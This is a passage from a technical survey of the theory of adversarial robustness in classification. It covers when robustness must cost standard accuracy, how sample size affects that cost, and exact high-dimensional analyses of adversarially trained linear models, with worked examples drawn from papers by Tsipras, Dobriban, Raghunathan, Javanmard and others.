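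More data cannot always pay for the adversary. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reviews results that assume only that the probability of a label varies smoothly with the input. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) cites a minimax rate, for attacks chosen without reference to the fitted classifier, equal in order to the larger of

$$n^{-\beta(1+\alpha)/(2\beta+d)}\quad\text{and}\quad r^{\beta(1+\alpha)}.$$

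Here $r$ is the perturbation budget, $\beta$ measures the smoothness, and $\alpha$ is larger when fewer inputs are almost equally likely to belong to either class. The first term falls as $n$ grows, but very slowly in high dimensions. The second does not depend on $n$, so once it is larger than the first, more examples no longer improve the rate.

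## Whether robustness must cost accuracy

Adversarially trained networks usually make more mistakes on unperturbed inputs than ordinarily trained ones. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* gives a recent example using six-layer transformers that sort images into two classes after seeing labelled examples of each. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered standard accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. On Caltech-256, it raised accuracy under attack from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered standard accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%, a drop smaller than the standard deviation between runs.

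A trade-off between robustness and accuracy could come from the distribution or from the limited sample. If it comes from the distribution, the classifier with the lowest robust error has a higher error on unperturbed inputs than some other classifier, and more data cannot remove the trade-off. If it comes from the sample, one classifier may minimize both errors, but adversarial training ends up further from it than ordinary training does. Theorists have built models of both cases.

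### The best robust direction for Gaussian classes

Take two equally likely classes with means $\theta$ and $-\theta$, but let the noise have any covariance matrix $\Sigma$, so that some directions are noisier than others. The adversary has an $\ell_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$. The margin of a linear classifier then has standard deviation $\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}$, and its robust error is $\Phi(-M(w))$ with

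$$M(w)=\frac{w^\top\theta-\varepsilon\|w\|_2}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}} .$$

The best robust weights maximise $M$. Rescaling $w$ does not change $M$, so one can fix $w^\top\Sigma w=1$ and maximise the numerator. With a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint, the maximum satisfies

$$\theta-\varepsilon\frac{w}{\|w\|_2}=\lambda\Sigma w .$$

Multiplying both sides by $w^\top$ shows that $\lambda$ equals the maximum itself, which is positive when $\varepsilon<\|\theta\|_2$. Now let $v=\lambda w$, which points in the same direction as $w$, and let $\tau=\varepsilon/\|v\|_2$. The equation becomes $\Sigma v+\tau v=\theta$, so

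$$v=(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\theta,\qquad \tau\,\big\|(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\theta\big\|_2=\varepsilon .$$

The left-hand side of the second equation rises from 0 towards $\|\theta\|_2$ as $\tau$ grows, so exactly one $\tau$ solves it. If the budget is $\|\theta\|_2$ or more, the adversary can move both means to the same point, so no classifier has a robust error below 50%.

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* and Dan et al. both show that no nonlinear classifier does better. Here the vector $z$ from the previous section, by which the adversary pushes the two class means towards each other, is $\tau v$.

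Without an adversary, $\tau=0$ and the best direction is $\Sigma^{-1}\theta$. A positive $\tau$ has the same effect on the weights as extra noise of variance $\tau$ in every direction. The effect is largest where the real noise is small, so the robust classifier relies less on precise but weak features.

When $\Sigma=\sigma^2I$, both formulas give a multiple of $\theta$, so the same classifier minimises both errors. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers* finds that, under an $\ell_2$ attack, the trade-off disappears only when $\theta$ lies in a single eigenspace of $\Sigma$, meaning that the noise has the same variance in every direction that carries signal.

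To illustrate the size of the effect, let $\theta=(2,\,0.4)$, let the two coordinates have variances 1 and 0.04, and let $\varepsilon=0.3$. Each mean is two standard deviations from zero, so the coordinates are equally informative without an adversary. A shift of 0.3 is 0.3 standard deviations in the first coordinate and 1.5 in the second. Solving for $\tau$ gives about 0.077.

| Weights | Standard error | Robust error |
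|---|---|---|
| $\Sigma^{-1}\theta=(2,\,10)$ | 0.23% | 4.0% |
| $(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\theta\approx(1.86,\,3.41)$ | 0.51% | 2.4% |

In the first row, the average margin is 8, its standard deviation is $\sqrt8\approx2.83$, and the adversary reduces the margin by $0.3\sqrt{104}\approx3.06$. The standard error is therefore $\Phi(-2.83)$ and the robust error is $\Phi(-1.75)$. The standard error in the second row is more than twice as large. These are population figures for a learner that knows $\theta$ and $\Sigma$, so the increase would remain with unlimited data.

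### Unequal classes and $\ell_\infty$ attacks

Noise that is the same in every direction does not rule out a trade-off if one class is more common. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, work out the case in which the positive class has probability $\pi$ and the noise has variance 1. For an $\ell_2$ budget below $\|\theta\|_2$, the best robust classifier is the sign of

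$$\Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\|\theta\|_2}\Big)x^\top\theta-\frac12\log\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

The direction is still $\theta$, but the threshold depends on $\varepsilon$. Under attack, an input provides weaker evidence about its class, so the classifier should give more weight to how common each class is.

In one of their examples, $\|\theta\|_2=1$, $\pi=0.2$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$. The threshold with the lowest standard error, 11.2%, has a robust error of 20.8%. The threshold with the lowest robust error, 18.6%, has a standard error of 13.7%. Always choosing the common class gives an error of 20% by either measure, so under attack the most accurate classifier does slightly worse than this constant answer.

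Dobriban and colleagues also prove that a more flexible model would not avoid this tradeoff. For every classifier, however complicated, there is a linear one with direction $\theta$ that has no higher standard error and no higher robust error. The proof uses the fact that, of all regions with a given probability under a Gaussian distribution, a half-space gains the least probability when expanded by $\varepsilon$ in every direction. The region where a classifier errs under attack is exactly this expansion of the region where it errs without an attack.

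With three classes, the loss of accuracy can be more drastic. Dobriban and colleagues place three Gaussian classes along a line, with 30% of the inputs in the middle class, and show that a classifier that never predicts the middle class can have a lower robust error than the most accurate classifier. A small change in the parameters can make the most robust classifier of this kind switch from predicting three classes to predicting two.

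Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, a trade-off can arise even with balanced classes and equal noise. The best robust weights are found by shrinking each coordinate of $\theta$ towards zero by up to $\varepsilon$, as in the previous section, which usually changes the direction of the weight vector. For instance, suppose one coordinate of $\theta$ is 2, 100 others are 0.2, $\sigma=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.3$. The weights $w=\theta$ have a standard error of 0.23% and a robust error of 31%. The robust classifier uses only the large coordinate, with a standard error of 2.3% and a robust error of 4.5%.

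*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* traces such trade-offs to a mismatch between the norm that limits the adversary and the geometry of the noise. If the adversary's unit ball has the same shape as the noise ellipsoid, the same classifier is best for every perturbation budget.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known model of a population trade-off. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The first feature equals $y$ with probability $p\ge\frac12$ and $-y$ otherwise. There are also $d$ weak features, each normal with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is of order $1/\sqrt d$. A single weak feature carries almost no information about the label, but the average of all $d$ can predict it very accurately.

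An $\ell_\infty$ adversary with $\varepsilon=2\eta$ can move the mean of every weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$. For large $d$ this budget is far too small to change the sign of the first feature. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a standard error of at most $\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

The proof compares attacked inputs with natural ones. After the attack, an input with label $y$ and a correct first feature has weak features that point to $-y$. Inputs like this also occur naturally, with label $-y$ and a wrong first feature. A classifier assigns both the same label, so whenever it gets the attacked input right, it gets the natural one wrong. The attacked inputs have probability $p$ and their natural counterparts $1-p$, which gives the factor $p/(1-p)$. The remaining attacked inputs, whose first feature was already wrong,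 look like natural inputs with a correct first feature, and the same comparison gives the smaller factor $(1-p)/p$.

Let $p=0.95$, $d=10{,}000$, $\eta=0.03$ and $\varepsilon=0.06$. A classifier that averages the weak features has a standard error of 0.13% but a robust error of 99.87%. A classifier that uses only the first feature has a standard and robust error of 5%. By the bound, any classifier with a standard error of 1% has a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

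The bound applies even to a learner that knows the distribution, so the trade-off does not depend on sample size. The trade-off requires the first feature to be wrong for some inputs. As $p$ approaches 1, the factor $p/(1-p)$ grows without limit and the bound becomes vacuous. At $p=1$, the first feature alone gives a classifier with perfect standard and robust accuracy.

Whether robustness must reduce accuracy also depends on what counts as a robust error. In the numerical example, the attack reverses the prediction of the most accurate possible classifier. If that classifier is the reference in the definition of Suggala and colleagues, the perturbation has changed the label, so changing the prediction is not an error. This argument is much weaker for photographs with perturbations so small that people see no change.

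### A cost that more data would remove

In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) and *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues constructed problems in which one predictor has both the lowest standard error and the lowest robust error, yet adversarial training on a finite sample raises the standard error. The training problems are convex, so failed optimisation cannot explain the increase.

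Their first construction is a regression problem whose true function resembles a staircase. The function is flat near each typical input, so small perturbations do not change the correct answer, but it rises steadily over longer distances. The learner fits a smooth curve. With few examples, ordinary training finds a nearly straight line, which follows the overall trend well. Adversarial training has to make the curve flat around every training input, and a smooth curve that does this can stray far from the staircase elsewhere. With examples on every step, the learner can fit the whole staircase, and adversarial training no longer reduces accuracy.

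The later paper analyses linear regression without label noise, where the learner picks the shortest weight vector that fits its data. An example with three possible inputs shows the mechanism. Let the inputs be the unit vectors $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$, with probabilities 0.01, 0.495 and 0.495, and let the true weights be $w^*=(2,0,1)$. The adversary may add any multiple of $(1,1,-2)$ between $-1/2$ and $1/2$ to the input. Since $w^*$ is orthogonal to this vector, the true weights predict every label perfectly, with or without an attack.

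Suppose the training set contains only $e_3$, whose label is 1. Ordinary training returns $(0,0,1)$, which is wrong only on the rare input $e_1$ and has a mean squared error of 0.04. Adversarial training must also make the prediction constant along $(1,1,-2)$, which requires $w_1+w_2=2$. The shortest solution is $(1,1,1)$. This is closer to $w^*$ than $(0,0,1)$ is, but it is wrong on the common input $e_2$, and its mean squared error on unperturbed inputs is about 0.51. Averaged over the random choice of the single training example, the error is 0.29 for ordinary training and 0.52 for adversarial training.

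The extra constraint is true, but it still increases the test error because the learner satisfies it by changing a weight that affects that error more. Adding a second example can reverse the effect. From $e_2$ and $e_3$ together, adversarial training recovers $w^*$ exactly, while ordinary training still has an error of 0.04. Once the sample contains all three inputs, both methods have zero error.

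Raghunathan and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes. Adversarial training gave a higher standard error than ordinary training, and the difference shrank as the subsets grew. This would be expected if limited data caused much of the difference on CIFAR-10. It does not establish that more data would eliminate the difference, which remained even with the full training set of 50,000 images. A later section covers their proposed remedy, self-training on unlabelled inputs.

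### How far apart image classes are

If the images themselves forced a trade-off, one would expect some images of different classes to lie very close together. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found that the smallest $\ell_\infty$ distance between two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels was about 0.21, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The usual perturbation budget is 8/255, or about 0.031, and two images more than twice that far apart (about 0.063) cannot be perturbed into the same image. They found the classes well separated in this sense on several other image datasets too.

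If the classes of a whole distribution are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class is perfectly robust and accurate. An input perturbed by at most $\varepsilon$ is still within $\varepsilon$ of its own class and more than $\varepsilon$ from every other class, so its label does not change. Yang and colleagues conclude from this that robustness and accuracy are not inherently in conflict on these datasets.

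A related calculation in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* gives the lowest robust error that any classifier can have on a balanced set of images from two classes. If two images of different classes lie within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, every classifier is wrong on at least one of them under attack, so the minimum is found by pairing off as many such images as possible. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks on two classes from each of three image datasets, the classes were very well separated. For $\ell_2$ attacks, the errors of adversarially trained networks exceeded the minimum by an amount that grew with the attack budget, most clearly on CIFAR-10.

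These measurements show that, for the usual budgets, some function classifies every image in the datasets correctly, perturbed or not, so the images themselves do not make errors unavoidable. The measurements are much weaker evidence about the distribution the images came from, because the lowest robust error on a sample is on average no higher than the lowest on the distribution, and can be far lower.

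In a sample of 50,000 inputs from the model of Tsipras and colleagues, with the numbers used above, the smallest $\ell_\infty$ distance between the classes is about 4.4, more than 30 times $2\varepsilon$. The distance is this large because any two inputs differ in 10,000 independently noisy coordinates. The sample is very well separated by the test of Yang and colleagues, yet every classifier faces a severe trade-off between accuracy and robustness on the distribution. Since sampled points are often far apart in high dimensions, a better reason to think that an accurate and robust classifier exists for photographs is that people still recognise the perturbed images.

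Separation also does not guarantee that a learner can find such a classifier, because the nearest-class rule requires knowing the whole class and a learner has only its training images. Yang and colleagues tested several robust training methods and concluded that some did not make the network smooth enough around its inputs and others generalised poorly. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, improved generalisation. Their result is therefore compatible with the finite-sample explanation of Raghunathan and colleagues.

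### How more data can widen the difference

In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) give a model in which more data can widen the gap in standard test loss between adversarial and ordinary training on the same sample. They call this the cross generalisation gap, which is not the same as the robust generalisation gap. A gap that comes from limited data should instead shrink as the sample grows.

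Given the label $y$, the coordinates of $x$ are independent Gaussians with mean $y\theta_j$ (where $\theta_j\ge0$) and standard deviation $\sigma_j$. The loss is linear, $-y\,w^\top x$, so a larger margin always lowers it. Without a limit on the weights, the loss could decrease indefinitely, so Chen and colleagues restrict each weight to $[-W, W]$. The adversary can perturb $x$ by at most $\varepsilon$ in $\ell_\infty$ norm.

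Let $u=\frac1n\sum_i y_ix_i$ be the label-weighted mean of the sample. By the dual-norm identity, the empirical robust risk is

$$-\sum_j\big(u_jw_j-\varepsilon|w_j|\big),$$

and each coordinate can be minimised separately. If $|u_j|>\varepsilon$, the best weight is $W$ times the sign of $u_j$. If $|u_j|<\varepsilon$, any nonzero weight costs more in the second term than it gains in the first, and the best weight is 0. The ordinary learner always uses $W$ times the sign of $u_j$. The adversarially trained learner thus drops exactly those coordinates whose sample mean is smaller than the budget.

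Dropping a coordinate costs $W\theta_j$ in standard test loss if the ordinary learner has its sign right, and saves the same amount if it has the sign wrong. Averaged over training sets, the difference between the two models is

$$g_n=W\sum_j\theta_j\Big(\mathbb P[0<u_j<\varepsilon]-\mathbb P[-\varepsilon<u_j<0]\Big).$$

Since $u_j$ is normal with mean $\theta_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j/\sqrt n$, this equals

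$$g_n=W\sum_j\theta_j\left[2\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{\sqrt n\,\theta_j}{\sigma_j}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{\sqrt n(\theta_j-\varepsilon)}{\sigma_j}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{\sqrt n(\theta_j+\varepsilon)}{\sigma_j}\right)\right].$$

The published formula is twice as large. In their proof, Chen and colleagues assign the full weight, with the wrong sign, to a coordinate with $|u_j|<\varepsilon$, although a weight of zero has a lower robust loss. The factor of two does not affect whether $g_n$ rises or falls.

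For a single coordinate with $\theta=1$, $\sigma=2$ and $W=1$, the difference in loss is as follows.

| Examples | $\varepsilon=0.5$ | $\varepsilon=0.9$ | $\varepsilon=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| 256 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 1.00 |

The last column shows what Chen and colleagues call the strong adversary regime, in which $\varepsilon$ exceeds every $\theta_j$. With few examples, $u_j$ is so noisy that it often lies outside the budget, and the robust learner keeps the coordinate. The ordinary learner often gets the coordinate's sign wrong, so it gains little from using it. As $n$ grows, $u_j$ converges to $\theta_j$, which is inside the budget. The robust learner then always drops the coordinate, and the ordinary learner always uses it correctly. The difference rises with every added example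 towards $W\sum_j\theta_j$, the difference between the two population solutions under this loss. It rises because more data bring each learner closer to its own population solution.

In the weak adversary regime, $\varepsilon$ is smaller than every positive $\theta_j$, and with unlimited data both learners keep every useful coordinate. The difference rises at first, because the ordinary learner gets better at choosing signs while the robust learner still drops coordinates by accident. Later it falls to zero. For equal coordinates, Chen and colleagues prove that the rise lasts at least until

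$$n=2\log\!\left(\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon/\theta}\right)\frac{\sigma^2}{\theta^2}.$$

For $\varepsilon=0.9$ in the table this is about 18 examples, and the number grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ approaches $\theta$. Seeing the difference grow is therefore not enough to tell whether it will ever shrink. Chen and colleagues find the same two regimes for inputs whose coordinates each take only two values, although there the difference oscillates around a rising or falling trend.

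Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, ask more directly whether the standard loss of the adversarially trained model itself can rise with more data. In the same Gaussian setting, they report that this loss falls steadily for a weak adversary and eventually rises for a strong one. For budgets just below $\theta$, they report a double descent, in which the loss falls, rises and falls again.

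The strong regime holds up. For $\varepsilon=1.5$ in the example above, the loss of the robust model is $-0.30$ after four examples, $-0.16$ after 16 and $-0.02$ after 64, because the model gives up its only feature. The double descent does not. With the correct minimiser, the expected standard loss is

$$-W\sum_j\theta_j\left[\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{\sqrt n(\theta_j-\varepsilon)}{\sigma_j}\right)+\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{\sqrt n(\theta_j+\varepsilon)}{\sigma_j}\right)-1\right],$$

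and both $\Phi$ terms increase with $n$ whenever $\varepsilon<\theta_j$. The loss then falls with every added example. For $\varepsilon=0.9$ it goes from $-0.51$ after four examples to $-0.58$ after 16 and $-0.79$ after 256. If one instead reverses the sign of the dropped weights, as in the proof of Chen and colleagues, the sequence is $-0.34$, $-0.20$ and $-0.58$, which is a double descent. The middle regime of Min and colleagues therefore probably rests on the same slip.

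### How much depends on the linear loss

The linear loss depends only on the average margin, but the number of mistakes also depends on the margin's spread. A model with a lower linear loss can therefore make more mistakes. Suppose 2,500 coordinates all have $\theta_j=1$ and $\sigma_j=20$, with $n=400$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$. The ordinary learner uses every coordinate and has the right sign on 84% of them. The robust learner keeps about 76% of the coordinates and has the right sign on 91% of those, because it drops the coordinates whose signs are least certain.

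With $W=1$, the average test margin is 1,707 for the ordinary model and 1,562 for the robust one, so the robust model has the worse linear loss. But its margin also has a smaller standard deviation, 871 instead of 1,000, and its standard error is about 3.6%, compared with about 4.4% for the ordinary model. Adversarial training improves accuracy here even though it worsens the linear loss, so the weak-regime result of Chen and colleagues is about loss and does not carry over to standard error.

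The strong-regime result depends less on the choice of loss. Dobriban and colleagues prove that, for their Gaussian classes and a linear classifier without a threshold term, minimising the population robust risk under any strictly decreasing loss gives the same direction as minimising the robust error. The linear loss is also strictly decreasing, but the limits on individual weights restrict which directions the learner can choose. Without those limits, a learner using the logistic loss would shrink the weights gradually instead of keeping or dropping them whole, but with unlimited data it would still drop every coordinate with $\theta_j<\varepsilon$. In the earlier $\ell_\infty$ example, dropping these coordinates raises the standard error from 0.23% to 2.3%, so minimising the population robust risk can increase the error rate as well as the loss.

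Min and colleagues also prove a result for the 0-1 loss, in what they call the Manhattan model. There are $N$ columns, each with one positive input at height $h$ above a horizontal axis and one negative input at height $-h$. The classifier is a boundary whose height can differ from column to column, and among equally good boundaries the learner chooses the one closest to the axis. Suppose that $\varepsilon$ exceeds $2h$. A learner that has seen only the positive input of some column has to lower the boundary there to $h-\varepsilon$, which is below $-h$, and then it misclassifies the negative input. The expected standard error after $n$ examples is

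$$\frac12\left[1-\Big(1-\frac1N\Big)^n\right],$$

which rises from 0 towards 50%.

More data hurt in this model only because the tie-breaking rule gives the learner a perfect boundary before it has seen any data. The budget is also so large that every classifier has a robust error of at least 50%. Min and colleagues describe the model as highly simplified and unlikely to suit real problems. They report similar rises in simulations of support vector machines, linear regression, and Gaussian classification with the 0-1 loss.

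In the squared-loss regression experiments of Chen and colleagues, at least the early part of the widening reflects the ordinary model catching up. With a single normally distributed input, the difference grew with the sample size at every budget they tried, even 0.05, but it started far below zero. With one example, ordinary least squares divides the noise by an input that may be close to zero, so its expected error is infinite, while adversarial training keeps the weight small. When the inputs were positive whole numbers with mean 6, the difference shrank with more data for budgets up to 6 and grew for larger ones.

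Experiments on trained networks show both patterns. Tsipras and colleagues varied the size of the training set and found that adversarial training improved standard accuracy when examples were few, especially on MNIST, and reduced it when they were plentiful. This resembles the regression experiment, where robustness at first helps by constraining a model that has too little data. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss of standard accuracy shrank as the training set grew. We cannot tell from either trend what would happen with unlimited data, because the difference may change direction at a sample size that nobody has tried. That sample size can be computed in the Gaussian models, but the calculation requires $\theta$, $\sigma$ and $\varepsilon$, and the first two have no known counterpart for photographs. A later section gives exact error curves for linear models when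 the number of examples grows in proportion to the dimension.

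## Linear models solved exactly at a fixed ratio of samples to dimensions

In a population analysis, the number of examples $n$ grows while the dimension $d$ stays fixed, and the error in the learned weights vanishes. In the proportional regime, both grow while the ratio $\alpha=n/d$ stays constant. Each weight becomes more accurate, but there are also more weights, so their combined error approaches a nonzero value that depends on $\alpha$.

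The label-weighted mean $\hat w$ makes this easy to see. In the Gaussian model, let $\theta$ have length $V$ and let the adversary have an $\ell_2$ budget. The overlap of $\hat w$ with $\theta$ stays at $V^2$, but noise raises the squared length of $\hat w$ to $L^2=V^2+\sigma^2/\alpha$, so the robust test error tends to

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon-V^2/L}{\sigma}\right).$$

On the training inputs the average margin is higher by $\sigma^2/\alpha$, and the robust error tends to $\Phi((\varepsilon-L)/\sigma)$. For $V=2$, $\sigma=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$:

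| $n/d$ | Robust training error | Robust test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.0% | 18.0% |
| 1 | 4.1% | 9.9% |
| 4 | 5.9% | 7.5% |
| unlimited | 6.7% | 6.7% |

A population analysis gives only the last row. The 17-point robust generalisation gap in the first row remains however large $d$ becomes, provided that $n$ grows no faster than $d$.

### Reducing a trained classifier to a few numbers

The weights found by adversarial training usually have no formula, because they minimise a sum over all the examples. However, the robust test error depends on the weights only through their overlap with the true direction, their length and their dual norm. In the proportional regime, the variation between training sets vanishes and these three quantities converge to constants. The constants solve a small system of equations that depends only on $\alpha$, the budget, the loss and the signal strength.

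Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, derive such a system in four steps.

1. They solve the adversary's problem exactly. For squared loss and an $\ell_2$ budget, the worst loss on an example is proportional to $(|y-x^\top w|+\varepsilon\|w\|_2)^2$.
2. They rewrite the minimisation as a min-max problem in which the data matrix $X$ appears only in a term $u^\top Xz$. Here $z$ is the error in the weights, and $u$ has one entry per example.
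3. They replace $u^\top Xz$ by $\|z\|_2\,g^\top u+\|u\|_2\,h^\top z$, where $g$ and $h$ are independent normal vectors. A result called the convex Gaussian minimax theorem guarantees that, under suitable conditions, the solutions of the two problems have the same summaries in the limit. The replacement turns $nd$ random numbers into $n+d$.
4. In the new problem the directions of $u$ and $z$ can be optimised by hand. What remains is a min-max problem in five ordinary numbers, which a computer solves quickly.

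The theorem needs a Gaussian data matrix and a problem that is convex in the weights, so the method does not extend directly to deep networks.

Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) use a different proof in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*. They construct an iterative algorithm, a form of approximate message passing, that converges to the trained classifier. A few averages describe the algorithm's state after each step. Requiring these averages to stay the same after another step gives eight equations in eight unknowns.

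### Regression: shrinking the weights can help or hurt

Javanmard and colleagues study labels $y=x^\top\theta_0+\text{noise}$ with standard normal inputs and an $\ell_2$ adversary. Write $S$ for the expected squared error on unperturbed inputs (the standard risk) and $N$ for the length of the learned weights, both scaled so that they stay finite as $d$ grows. With a test budget $\varepsilon$, the adversarial risk is

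$$S+\varepsilon^2N^2+2\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\,\varepsilon N\sqrt S .$$

A learner can lower adversarial risk by predicting more accurately or by using shorter weights. With unlimited data, the weights that minimize it are $c\,\theta_0$ for some $c$ below 1. When the signal and the noise both have size 1 and $\varepsilon=0.5$, $c$ is about 0.52. Shrinking the weights from $\theta_0$ by this factor lowers the adversarial risk from 2.05 to 1.76 but raises the standard risk from 1 to 1.23, so there is a trade-off between the two population risks.

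With limited data, the same shrinkage can also lower the standard risk. Ordinary least squares has a standard risk of $1+1/(\alpha-1)$ in these units, which is 2 at two examples per dimension. Halving the weights also halves their noise, which lowers the risk to 1.5. At ten examples per dimension, the weights contain little noise, so halving them raises the risk from 1.11 to 1.28.

Javanmard and colleagues' exact curves for adversarial training follow the same pattern as simple halving. Below one example per dimension, small and moderate training budgets lower the standard risk. This benefit weakens as $\alpha$ grows above 1. At $\alpha=10$, the standard risk barely changes at small budgets and then rises steeply. The training budget that gives the lowest standard risk therefore falls with more examples per dimension. Javanmard and colleagues also prove that, as $\alpha$ grows, varying the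 training budget traces out the best trade-off between the two risks that any weights can achieve.

Ordinary least squares also shows double descent. As the number of dimensions grows relative to the number of examples, the standard risk rises sharply near $d=n$, where the model can first fit the training set exactly, and then falls again. Under adversarial training, the peak moves to larger values of $d/n$ as the budget grows. A sample size that is bad for ordinary training may therefore cause no problem for adversarial training, and vice versa.

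### Two Gaussian classes

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2020), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, study the Gaussian model with $\ell_p$ attack budgets and losses such as the logistic loss. They find a critical ratio of samples to dimensions, $\alpha_*$, below which some linear classifier almost certainly classifies every training example correctly under attack, and above which almost certainly none does. A larger budget lowers $\alpha_*$.

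Below $\alpha_*$, gradient descent converges to the classifier with the largest worst-case margin on the training set. For an $\ell_2$ attack, this means maximising

$$\min_i\,y_iw^\top x_i-\varepsilon$$

over weights of length 1. The budget only subtracts a constant, so every budget for which the data remain separable gives the same classifier as ordinary training. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi accordingly find that standard accuracy does not depend on $\varepsilon$ in this regime. Robust accuracy falls in their plots only because they raise the test budget together with the training budget.

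Above $\alpha_*$, a larger $\ell_2$ budget raises standard accuracy at every plotted ratio, because it moves the learned weights towards the direction of the label-weighted mean. Once $\varepsilon$ reaches the length of this mean, adversarial training returns $w=0$. Just below that point, the weights are so small that the logistic loss is almost linear, so the learner returns nearly the mean's direction. All directions of $\theta$ are equally likely in this model, so the mean's direction is the best estimate the data allow.

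For an $\ell_2$ attack on this model, standard and robust error both depend only on the angle between $\hat w$ and $\theta$. The training budget with the best standard accuracy therefore also gives the best robust accuracy at every test budget, so there is no particular reason to match the training budget to the expected attack. The population analysis cannot show this, because with unlimited data every useful training budget gives the direction $\theta$.

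The $\ell_\infty$ curves are less regular. As the budget grows from zero, standard accuracy falls while the data remain separable, then rises, then falls again. The second turning point shifts with $\alpha$. An experimenter who tried only two budgets could conclude that adversarial training helps or harms accuracy, depending on which two. At any fixed budget, however, standard accuracy in these curves always improves with $n/d$, with no double descent.

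In Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi's simulations, $d$ is only 400, but the averages over 100 runs lie almost exactly on the predicted curves. So the limits are useful at moderate sizes, at least for Gaussian data.

### Unequal features and the choice of regulariser

Tanner and colleagues draw the inputs from a single Gaussian instead of the two clusters. The label depends on the sign of $\theta_0^\top x$ plus noise. They divide the coordinates into blocks, which can differ in variance, importance for the label and how strongly the adversary can perturb them. The training adversary may distribute its budget over the blocks differently from the test adversary.

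Without label noise, the standard error of the learned weights is their angle to $\theta_0$ divided by $\pi$, with the angle measured in the geometry of the data. The boundary error depends on the same angle and on the length of the weights in the norm set by the attack. Tanner and colleagues describe a tension in which better alignment lowers the standard error but raises the boundary error. The boundary error rises because it counts only inputs that the classifier would otherwise get right, and a more accurate classifier gets more inputs right. If the length of the weights in the attack's norm stays fixed relative to the spread of the margins, the sum of the two errors always falls as alignment improves. A real trade-off arises when a classifier can gain protection by turning its weights towards directions that the attack affects less.

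With one block there are no such directions, and Tanner and colleagues prove that the effect of adversarial training then disappears as data accumulate. For any training budget, the standard and robust errors differ from those of ordinary training by at most a constant divided by $\alpha$. Adversarial training may still change the errors in this model when data are scarce.

With two blocks of features, one robust and one not, the errors depend on how the training budget is distributed, even with abundant data. The more the training adversary attacks the non-robust block, the higher the standard error and the lower the boundary error. Their sum can rise or fall, but for a small enough test budget, moving some protection towards the non-robust block lowers it. Attacking all features equally generally worked well, because a uniform attack affects the non-robust features most.

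Whether the training budget needs tuning depends on the direction of the attack. If the attack acts mainly on directions irrelevant to the label, a large budget makes the classifier ignore them, and the boundary error goes to zero without loss of accuracy. If it acts on the direction of $\theta_0$, there is a single best budget, which the learner has to find by validation.

Tanner and colleagues tested whether adversarial training is only a complicated way of penalising large weights. They chose the strength of an ordinary $\ell_2$ penalty separately for each training budget, and the errors still depended on the budget. For small budgets, they show that adversarial training approximately adds two penalties, one proportional to a norm of the weights and one to its square.

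Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, keep the single Gaussian cloud, with equal variance in all directions, but allow $\ell_p$ attacks combined with penalties in other norms. The errors again depend on three summaries of the weights: their overlap with the truth, their length and their dual norm. They find that penalising this dual norm, which for an $\ell_\infty$ attack is the sum of the absolute weights, can considerably improve both robustness and accuracy.

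The choice of penalty matters most when $n/d$ is small, and it matters more as the attack gets stronger. This is plausible because the dual norm determines how much the adversary reduces each margin, and when data are scarce, many classifiers fit almost equally well. The best penalty depends on the attack, so the result does not support using the $\ell_1$ penalty in every case.

### Adversarial training that lowers robust accuracy

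Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, prove that adversarial training can reduce accuracy against the attack it was trained on, whereas in the results so far it has at worst failed to help. The first coordinate of their inputs is $yr/2$, which determines the label, and the other $d-1$ coordinates are noise. The adversary can move only the first coordinate, by less than $r/2$, so it never changes the true label. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate therefore makes no mistakes, with or without an attack, and could be learned from unlimited data.

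With fewer than $d-1$ examples, the noise coordinates can also separate the training set by chance. Let $\gamma$ be the largest margin they allow for weights of length 1. A classifier that puts weight $a$ on the signal and total weight $b$ on the noise, with $a^2+b^2=1$, can then have a worst-case training margin of

$$a\Big(\frac r2-\varepsilon_{\mathrm{train}}\Big)+b\gamma .$$

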